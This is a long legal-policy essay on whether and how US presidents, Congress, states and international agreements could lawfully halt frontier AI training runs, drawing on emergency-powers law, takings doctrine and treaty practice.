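The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away its liberty or property. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden a fuller procedure would place on the government. The government can act first in a real emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

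That case is the government's best precedent for stopping a training run overnight. Lin found no such urgency in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon tested every new model and decided when to deploy it. Earlier notice would also have let the company correct the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. The D.C. Circuit thought the need to move quickly justified a later hearing. It added that any failure to give advance notice under the 2018 law was harmless, because the Pentagon eventually shared its evidence, considered Anthropic's response and stood by its decision.

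The developer would reply that a company can often correct a technical mistake in an hour, so even an urgent order leaves time for a phone call. The need to stop a run tonight also doesn't excuse failing to hold a hearing next week. Mark and Scher consider due process a small obstacle to a licensing system, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. No statute defines this for frontier training, so a developer would have to base a due process claim on its existing property and contracts.

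### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If officials took over a data centre and ran it themselves, the government would probably have to compensate the owner. In 1951, the Supreme Court required compensation for a coal mine the government had seized to avert a strike.

An order that only forbids training is harder to classify as a taking. Courts look at its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Gold mine owners received no compensation when the government closed their mines during wartime but left them in possession. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended.

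A developer could answer that, unlike land, AI chips lose value every month, and a model that is a year late may be worth very little. That argument has some force against a long halt but much less against a two-week one. The developer would have a separate claim if the government made it reveal its weights or training methods to others, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property.

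None of this would restart the training run, because to recover a large sum the company would normally have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order officials to lift a halt.

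## How Congress and the states can check an emergency

A developer that fails in court can still ask Congress to end the emergency behind the president's order. Under the original National Emergencies Act of 1976, a majority in each chamber could end an emergency without the president's agreement. It now takes two-thirds of each chamber unless the president agrees, and Congress has never reached two-thirds in both.

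### How a majority became two-thirds

The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. This was a legislative veto, in which Congress gave the executive a power but kept the right to cancel particular uses of it.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in a deportation case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service suspended his deportation. In December 1975 the House cancelled the suspension under a statute that let either chamber do so alone. The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It held that the House had legislated, because its vote changed a person's legal rights, and that legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress would now have to either withhold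 powers the executive needed or give up control over them. Congress left the emergency powers in law and so gave up control over them.

In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives instead of 218, and 67 senators instead of 51. The procedure still works when the president signs the resolution. In April 2023 Joe Biden signed one ending the COVID-19 emergency, a month before he had planned to end it himself.

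### The duty to consider a vote

The act requires each chamber to meet every six months during an emergency to consider a vote on ending it. Once a member introduces a resolution, the committee has fifteen calendar days to report it and the chamber has three more to vote. The other chamber then has the same eighteen days. A resolution could therefore take thirty-six days to reach the president, and a two-week halt to a training run would be over by then.

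For more than forty years neither chamber held such a vote. Opponents of Ronald Reagan's trade embargo on Nicaragua argued in court that Congress's inaction had ended the underlying emergency. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, reasoned that Congress wanted to give an emergency's opponents a way to force a vote, not to require its supporters to vote to continue it.

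### The border wall and the Canadian tariffs

In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency and the Senate voted 59–41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, by 54–41 in the Senate and 236–174 in the House. Trump vetoed that too, and the Senate voted 53–36 to override him, seven votes short.

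In Trump's current term, opponents of his tariffs have struggled even to get both chambers to vote. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency he had used to justify tariffs on Canada. House leaders had already blocked a vote in their chamber with a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days, so the fifteen-day deadline never arrived. In February 2026 the House refused to extend that rule and voted 219–211 to end the emergency. Nine days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, before the chambers had passed the same text. Neither chamber's vote was close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

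Even a simple majority can be fragile. On June 23, 2026, the Senate voted 50–48 to adopt a House resolution against the war in Iran. *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (ABC News, 2026) describes the resolution as symbolic, and it concerned war powers rather than a declared emergency. The next day Trump berated Republican senators in person, and Senator Bill Cassidy, who had voted for the resolution, received a private briefing at the White House. That night Cassidy voted against a nearly identical measure, and the Senate rejected it (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*, 2026). A president defending an AI halt could also brief senators privately, and few of them could check what they heard about a model's abilities.

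### Money, hearings, expiry and repeal

Congress can also refuse to fund a president's actions. It could add a clause to a spending bill that bars the Commerce Department from spending money to enforce a particular order. A president who needs the rest of the bill may sign it. But stopping a training run costs the government very little, so a funding ban would be less of an obstacle to that than to building a wall. A ban could do more against a long halt, because the government would have to pay for inspectors.

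Committees can hold hearings and demand documents. Much of what the public knows about how the Commerce Department reached its decision on Anthropic comes from Jeffrey Kessler's testimony in July. Members in the minority usually cannot issue subpoenas and rely on letters, such as the one five Democratic senators sent in August. Committees also need to know what to ask for, but presidents keep secret draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for catastrophes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, has supported a bill that would require presidents to disclose these documents to the relevant committees.

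Expiry dates give Congress more leverage than any of these checks, because a president who wants to keep a power must win a vote to renew it. The Defense Production Act will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends it, but IEEPA and the 2018 export control law have no expiry date.

Congress could also repeal the powers themselves, since it granted most of them, as Goitein (2025) stresses in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has proposed repealing the Communications Act provision that might let a president shut down internet traffic. A president can veto a repeal as well as a resolution to end an emergency, so repeal is most likely to succeed when the president is willing to give up the power or badly wants something else in the same bill.

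### Proposals to make emergencies expire

Most reformers want to change the default so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser, 2026), which contains the Brennan Center's latest plan, counts 51 active emergencies and more than 130 statutory provisions that a declaration can activate. In *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (2026), Ilya Somin endorses the Brennan Center's section on emergency powers, though he describes the center as well to his left.

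Somin and Joshua Braver would give presidents less time, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). In Congress, the leading model is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, first introduced after the border emergency. House and Senate committees approved versions of it in December 2024 with a single vote against, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, but the bill expired when that Congress ended. The foundation found that nobody had reintroduced it in the current Congress.

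| Proposal | Initial period | Approval needed to continue | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braver and Somin | 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session | New legislation | Strong review, without deference to the president |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | A vote of Congress, for one year at a time | No new role for courts in its plan for the act, which relies on detailed reports to Congress |
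| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | A vote of Congress, for one year at a time | No new standard |

The ARTICLE ONE Act exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers* explains that IEEPA supports more than thirty sanctions programmes and Congress is not eager to take responsibility for them. Since presidents have relied solely or mainly on IEEPA in most declared emergencies, the bill would not apply to most of them. An order cutting off a Chinese company's access to rented processors could continue for years without a vote in Congress.

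Somin would close that gap by ending IEEPA measures after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extends them. The Cato Institute's version of this limit allows 20 days for most emergencies and 90 for those under IEEPA. Somin would also let courts decide whether sanctions respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and would bar sanctions against democratic allies. A president could then not use IEEPA to cut off a French or Japanese developer, however dangerous its model.

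Under the Brennan Center's plan, a president could halt an AI training run for two weeks without a vote in Congress, whereas under Braver and Somin's the vote would come just as the experts finished examining the model. A year-long halt would need Congress's approval under either plan. That approval could help the president in court, since an order that Congress has approved falls into the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories. But Congress might fail to act for reasons unrelated to the danger. Ordinary bills often need sixty votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could end a justified halt unless Congress also wrote a faster procedure.

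None of these plans would have forced a vote on the June controls on Anthropic's models, because those controls did not depend on a declared emergency. Reformers who worry about AI orders in particular would also have to amend the export control law.

### Would AI make emergency rule normal?

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic or existential risks from AI may normalise state and federal officials' use of emergency powers before any emergency occurs. The public has some way to judge whether a flood or an attack is an emergency, and such events eventually end. But officials could cite a forecast that a future model may escape control to justify emergency rule year after year, without any event proving the forecast wrong.

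On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026). A senator's speech doesn't give the president emergency powers, but a president who later declared an AI emergency could cite it as evidence that members of Congress shared the fear.

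Alan Rozenshtein has a similar worry, but he expects the emergencies to be real. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argues that emergency powers have been limited mainly because emergencies are rare and eventually end. He thinks AI could remove that limit by giving foreign attackers a permanent ability to attack American infrastructure. He imagines an AI attack on the power grid, after which the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and constitutional authority within hours and sets up automated monitoring of networks and payments. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring remains. The president's AI systems might also determine what counts as the next emergency.

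Rozenshtein also predicted that courts would defer almost automatically when a president invoked national security. Four months after his lecture, the Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs, and a district judge later threw out one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. Those rulings show that judges still enforce statutory limits, but they came months after the government acted, so his point about speed largely holds. His concern about machinery that outlives a crisis also applies to a halt. Officials would have to monitor data centres to check that no company was secretly training a model, and they might keep doing so after the halt ended.

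People who worry more about AI than about presidential power reply that ordinary lawmaking is too slow. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Even a popular bill can move slowly. The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, and the Senate still has not voted. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) want the federal government to be able to detect time-sensitive threats, including loss of control over a powerful system, and to have response plans ready, as it does for terrorism and pandemics.

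Congress can move fast when it agrees there is a crisis. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks on March 6, 1933, and Congress passed a law approving the closure three days later. But every member could see that the banks were failing. A dangerous training run might look normal from outside, and the company would probably dispute the government's account of it. Congress might not agree on the danger until the model had caused harm.

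Kornbluh and Frazier disagree less than they first appear to, because acting quickly does not require open-ended power. Kornbluh proposes statutes with specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that take effect if an agency misses them, rather than rule by decree. Frazier warns against using emergency powers too early, and has urged lawmakers to settle the scope of those powers before a crisis. A short-term emergency power with a defined threshold would address much of both concerns. They would still disagree about whether a forecast alone should trigger it.

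### What a governor could order

Frazier's warning also covers state officials, and some governors have broader emergency powers than the president. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution grants it, whereas states have a general power to protect health and safety, known as the police power.

California matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Its Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim an emergency when conditions such as cyberterrorism pose "extreme peril" to people or property. The governor may then exercise the state's police power in the affected area and take over private property, but must pay reasonable value for it. In 2021 a state appeals court held that the act lets governors issue orders that resemble legislation. A model attacking hospitals in Los Angeles would fit the act well. A governor who acted on a forecast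 about a model still in training would have a harder case to make, but would not need to find a foreign threat or a foreign interest in property.

*Chadha* does not bind the states, so California's legislature can still end an emergency by a concurrent resolution that the governor cannot veto. Several states tightened their rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 emergency law in 2020 because it gave the governor too much legislative power. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Reformers want Congress to set a similar limit on federal emergencies.

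State legislatures may have emergency powers of their own. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines the "continuity of government" provisions that 35 state constitutions adopted from a federal template during the Cold War. Legislatures have rarely used them, and courts have not settled what triggers them or what they allow. Frazier argues that scholars should answer these questions in calm conditions, and that legislatures should clarify the provisions by amendment. Because the template was written for the aftermath of a disaster, a legislature would have difficulty using the provisions to prevent one.

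California's AI laws do not give the state power to shut down a dangerous model. A 2024 law has the state's Office of Emergency Services assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties, according to the Governor of California (2024). A 2025 law created a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the same office and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. The office could therefore learn of a dangerous model, but the governor would have to use the general emergency act to stop it.

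On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit AI systems' ability to design their own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation in January. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the summary of the plan does not specify what evidence would count as an emergency. Without such a standard, a governor would have to make the judgment under pressure, and a court would have little basis for reviewing it.

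### Where federal authority displaces a state

A valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law or order, even in an emergency. Congress does not appear to have passed one that generally displaces state AI rules. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that until Congress acts, states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their residents. Under *Youngstown*, a president cannot stop them by executive order alone.

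The Constitution also limits how states may regulate interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states. That ruling would help California defend a ban on offering a dangerous model to its residents. An order to stop computers in Texas would be harder to defend because it would directly control conduct in another state. California could reply that it was regulating a company whose executives and engineers work in San Francisco. That reply would fail if the company had neither staff nor computers in California.

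States have even less power in foreign affairs. The Constitution forbids them to make treaties, so California could not take the president's place and accept China's offer of a mutual halt. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with sanctions Congress had left to the president. Three years later, in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*, the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies. The law conflicted with the president's foreign policy of settling Holocaust-era insurance claims through agreements with European governments, although those agreements did not expressly override state law.

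A California order that cut off only Chinese users would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if Washington was negotiating with Beijing about access to American models. An order that stopped a dangerous training run regardless of who the customers were would be easier to defend as a safety measure. If the president had promised China a halt, such an order would help keep that promise. If the president had instead agreed with China that both countries could continue training under joint inspection, the company could cite *Garamendi* and argue that California was undermining the agreement.

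## Four ways to make an international commitment

Only the federal government, not a state governor, can accept China's offer. The president can do so in four ways. The choice determines who else must agree, whether the promise binds the country, and what changes in American law.

International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding agreement between governments, but American lawyers reserve the word for agreements that two-thirds of the senators present have approved. They call every other binding agreement an executive agreement. Both kinds have the same status under international law.

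| Form | Who must approve it | Force abroad | Force at home | Example and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Binding | Equal to a statute, if courts can apply it without one | New START, 2010: over eight months from signature to Senate vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both chambers | Binding | That of the law approving it | Missile freeze, 1972: four months from signature to approval |
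| Sole executive agreement | Only the president | Binding | Narrow and disputed | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963: took effect on signature |
| Non-binding instrument | Only the president | Political | None | US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026: announced after a three-day summit |

Most international agreements the United States makes are no longer treaties. In its first fifty years under the Constitution, the country made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements, according to a 2026 draft on The ALI Adviser, the blog of the American Law Institute. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties fell from 69% of the total to less than 6%. Presidents have used treaties even less in recent years.

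Most executive agreements involve Congress. The same draft cites a study of agreements from 1946 to 1972, which found that 88.3% rested at least partly on a statute and 5.5% on the president's authority alone.

### A treaty in the Senate

After signing a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can report it back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays with the committee when a Congress ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Bill Clinton submitted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1997, and the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, refused to hold hearings on it for two years.

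Once the committee reports a treaty, senators can amend its text by simple majority. They then consider the resolution of ratification, a separate document that gives the Senate's consent. At this stage they can no longer change the treaty's text, but a simple majority can attach conditions. A reservation limits the obligations the United States accepts, an understanding explains how it interprets a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related issue. Mulligan notes that a president who rejects the conditions cannot ratify the treaty. The other country must also accept any amendment or reservation. A bare majority of senators could therefore exempt military models from a halt agreement, and China would have to decide whether to accept the change.

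In the final vote, the resolution needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, 67 must vote yes, so 34 can defeat the treaty. If ten are absent, 31 can defeat it. Opponents can also prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it. The rules require a one-day wait at two points. The Senate often waives these waits, but any senator can object.

When the Senate finally voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, it rejected it by 51 votes to 48. New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons, passed in December 2010 by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. The Senate can act faster. In 1963 it took seven weeks from the signing to approve the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After the Senate's vote, the president must still ratify a treaty, usually by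 exchanging formal documents with the other government.

### Approval by both chambers

The president can ask Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation instead of seeking the votes of 67 senators. The bill needs a simple majority in the House and the Senate, though it usually takes 60 senators to end debate. The president signs the bill and then tells the other government that the United States accepts the agreement. Congress can also approve agreements before anyone negotiates them, as it did in 1792 for agreements on delivering mail.

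Presidents have made all the country's comprehensive free trade agreements with majority approval from both houses of Congress. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. Opponents later sued, arguing that this made NAFTA void. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001, holding that what counts as a treaty requiring Senate ratification is a political question that courts do not decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) reports that scholars and policymakers now broadly accept the method for trade. Congress used to promise a quick vote on many trade deals, but the last law that did so expired in 2021 and never covered arms control or AI.

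The closest precedent for an AI halt comes from arms control. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. One permanently limited defences against ballistic missiles, and Nixon submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. The other, the SALT I interim agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while the two governments negotiated a more lasting agreement. Nixon submitted it to both chambers of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution at the end of September. Congress also used the resolution to influence the next negotiation, as the Senate does in treaty debates. At Senator Henry Jackson's insistence, the resolution urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with fewer strategic weapons than the Soviet Union.

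### Agreements on the president's authority alone

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct communications link between their capitals. It bound both governments immediately, without a vote in Congress. Arranging to communicate with another government is close to the centre of the president's diplomatic role.

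It is unclear how far the president's constitutional authority to make international agreements alone extends. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements settling financial claims against foreign governments, partly because they accompanied diplomatic recognition, but it has said little about other subjects. In recent reports to Congress, the State Department cited Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay. It described the authority in short bracketed phrases, such as "conduct of foreign relations", without explaining why that authority covered each agreement.

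Sole executive agreements are harder for a president to justify when they cover commerce. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, reasoning that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. The court may not have needed that reasoning to reach its result, because the president had also skipped a procedure required by statute. In 2022 some members of the Senate Finance Committee similarly wrote that sole executive agreements on broad matters of trade interfere with Congress's authority.

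A binding promise to warn China when a model escapes its developers' control would resemble the 1963 hotline agreement with the Soviet Union, and a president could probably make it alone. A promise that American companies will stop training models is much closer to the 1948 agreement with Canada on potato exports, which a federal appeals court held void in 1953, partly because Congress had not authorized it.

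### Promises without legal force

A president who wants to respond to China quickly can make a political commitment, which requires no vote and can take effect immediately. The legal basis the State Department gives for all the non-binding instruments it has reported since late 2023 is the president's authority under Article II to communicate with foreign governments and choose the form of diplomacy. If either government breaks such a commitment, it loses credibility but does not violate international law.

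Congress can still require a chance to review a commitment. Barack Obama's administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, but Congress passed a law requiring him to submit the text and wait while it considered disapproving the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) calls this kind of law "report-and-wait". In the Senate, 42 Democrats saved the deal by blocking a vote on disapproval. As a treaty, it would have needed 67 senators in favour.

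### Are frontier models armaments?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 (22 U.S.C. § 2573) limits the president's choice of form. It requires an Article II treaty or further legislation before any statute can be used to oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States" in a militarily significant way. The 1972 freeze met this condition because Congress approved it by law. If the act covers AI, it rules out a binding halt by the president alone but allows one through either a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement.

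The act's definition of arms control refers to "armaments of all kinds" without listing any. A president who wanted to avoid Congress would argue that a frontier model is a commercial product that mostly writes text and software, and that a private company's model is not an armament "of the United States". This argument is harder to make about a model that the Pentagon uses to plan operations or attack computer networks. The administration also weakened the argument in June 2026 by justifying export controls on two Anthropic models partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain them.

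Whether the act applies to a halt probably depends on what the halt covers. An agreement limited to products for the public might fall outside the act. But China would have little reason to accept a halt that let the Pentagon keep training more capable models, and the United States would have the same concern about the Chinese army. An agreement that either side could trust would have to include military models, which would limit what the armed forces could use. Such a halt therefore probably needs a treaty or a statute.

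The president's lawyers would have two replies. One is that the act restricts action under "this chapter or any other Act", which might not cover an agreement based only on the president's constitutional powers. That argument would put the president in open conflict with Congress's evident purpose, where presidential power is weakest under Justice Jackson's scheme.

The other reply, which has a precedent, is that a non-binding promise does not oblige the country to do anything. When the SALT I freeze was about to expire in 1977, Jimmy Carter's administration and the Soviet government each announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated. Carter's officials maintained that the announcement needed no vote because a statement of intent created no obligation. Both governments kept to the limits for years.

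### What the president must report

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 because presidents were making executive agreements that legislators did not know about. The act originally required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect, but it does not restrict what a president may promise.

Amendments in 2022 widened the duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The secretary must now report every month on agreements that officials signed or finalised in the previous month, including those not yet in effect. That gives Congress time to object before the country is bound. The secretary must also describe the legal authority for each agreement in detail, citing the specific section of any statute.

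For the first time, the act also covers non-binding instruments, if they could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. Under the State Department's regulation, officials consider, among other things, whether an instrument:

- matters to relations with another country;
- affects the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States;
- requires changes to American law;
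- is of interest to Congress or the public.

A political promise to halt frontier training would meet all four. Even if the department disagreed, the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee could bring the promise under the act by writing to the secretary. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this for the administration's arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department then handed over the diplomatic notes.

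The act has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, the bodies most likely to deal with military models. Officials must put binding oral agreements in writing, but the act has no such explicit rule for non-binding ones, so two leaders could reach an understanding in conversation and leave Congress nothing to read.

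### The Council of Europe's AI convention

On September 5, 2024, Joe Biden's administration signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, drafted it. Signing does not make the United States a party. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union. Neither Biden nor Trump appears to have asked the Senate or Congress to approve the treaty.

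The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three members, because the EU is not a member.

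The convention would not help a president stop a training run. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, explains that the convention applies mainly to public authorities and to companies acting for them, leaves each country discretion over other private developers, and excludes national defence. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to private companies as well, but the United States has not. The convention's main lesson for a halt agreement is that a signature can lead to little, since the United States has taken on none of the convention's obligations more than two years after signing it.

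### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first of their kind under the Trump administration. At their Washington summit in late September, the leaders added a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

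Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and the channel to alert each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

After the meeting, on November 20, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement appears to go further than the understanding Biden and Xi announced in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that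 selects hundreds of targets. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

All of these understandings appear to be non-binding. Congress has not voted on any of them, and neither government has published a text that creates legal obligations. None of the understandings limits how capable a model either country may train.

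The incident channel probably falls under the Case-Zablocki Act, since it matters to relations with China and has attracted wide public interest. The State Department may not have to publish the text until late January 2027. The military understanding could be exempt if it rests on the Pentagon's authority or if the two leaders only agreed to it orally. The same exemption might cover a memorandum on military crisis communications that the two governments agreed in September to sign, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). However, the State Department did report a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, citing the president's diplomatic authority for it.

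### Which form a halt would need

People who call for an "AI treaty" may be asking for more than they need. To an American legislator, "treaty" suggests a vote of 67 senators, but a congressional-executive agreement with China would bind the United States just as firmly and would need only a majority of the House and, in practice, 60 senators. The obvious alternative term, "international agreement", is also misleading, because it suggests that the president's signature might be enough. A signature would not be enough to impose a halt on private companies, because a promise to China gives the president no power over them.

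A halt agreement also needs a domestic law to enforce it. No existing emergency statute clearly lets a president stop an American company's training run, and Congress would have to fund inspectors and set penalties. The House must therefore vote on that law whichever form of agreement the president chooses. With a treaty, the president would need 67 senators to approve the treaty and then both chambers to pass the law. A single statute could approve the agreement and enforce it, which is a strong practical reason to prefer a congressional-executive agreement.

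The case for a treaty is that it would last longer. China would be giving up progress it could not easily recover, and would want to know whether the next Congress or president would keep the bargain. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which nearly always requires substantial support from both parties. In 2019 the law professor Julian Nyarko compared thousands of American agreements and found that treaties tended to outlast executive agreements. But presidents may choose treaties for commitments that already have broad support, which would explain some of the difference. A treaty does not guarantee that a commitment will last, since Congress can override it in domestic law with a later statute and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

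In several resolutions approving arms control treaties since the early 1990s, the Senate declared that it intended to approve militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. Those declarations do not bind today's senators, and the 1961 act expressly allows approval by legislation instead. But a president who avoided the two-thirds vote might lose senators who would otherwise have supported the halt, and would still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

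The congressional-executive agreement is the least demanding form that could make a halt both binding abroad and enforceable at home. A permanent cap on AI development would be worth submitting as a treaty if 67 senators would support it. A temporary halt might not need the added durability that the extra votes would provide. Nixon divided his two 1972 Moscow agreements in the same way, submitting the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, to the Senate and the five-year Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress.

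Even that freeze took four months to get through Congress. A president who had to answer Beijing the next morning would have to start with a non-binding promise, preferably one with an expiry date, and ask Congress to pass the law while the promise was in effect.

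## Using emergency powers to carry out an international agreement

A president who doubts that Congress will act in time might make the promise to China without Congress and enforce it under existing emergency statutes. Jimmy Carter ended the Iran hostage crisis this way in January 1981, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement less than six months later. Carter's deal is the best precedent for an overnight agreement on AI, but it gives little support for halting private AI training in the United States.

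### The Algiers Accords

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, President Carter declared the first emergency under IEEPA and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. American companies went to court over Iran's unpaid bills. The Treasury let them attach frozen property (tie it up as security for a later judgment) but reserved the right to withdraw that permission at any time.

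One of these companies was Dames & Moore, which had studied sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant and said that Iran owed it about $3.4 million. It sued in December 1979 and obtained court orders attaching the property of Iranian banks.

Algeria mediated between the two governments, and on January 19, 1981, they concluded an executive agreement known as the Algiers Accords. Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to end its citizens' lawsuits against Iran, cancel their attachments and judgments, and send their claims to a new international tribunal for binding arbitration. It also promised to transfer the Iranian assets in American banks by July 19, with $1 billion going into an account to pay the tribunal's awards.

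Carter issued ten executive orders the same day to carry out the deal. Ronald Reagan, who took office on January 20, confirmed them in February and suspended every claim that could go to the tribunal. Congress did not vote on any of this. Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case against Iran and was trying to collect. It sued the American government in April. The government warned that Iran could treat the United States as in breach if the assets were not transferred by July 19, so the Supreme Court took the case before an appeals court could rule. It decided *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on July 2.

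### Moving the frozen assets

Dames & Moore argued that IEEPA only let a president freeze or release foreign property. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, replied that this reading would make the words "transfer", "compel" and "nullify" meaningless. He described frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" for dealing with a hostile country, and the president would have little to bargain with if every creditor could attach a share.

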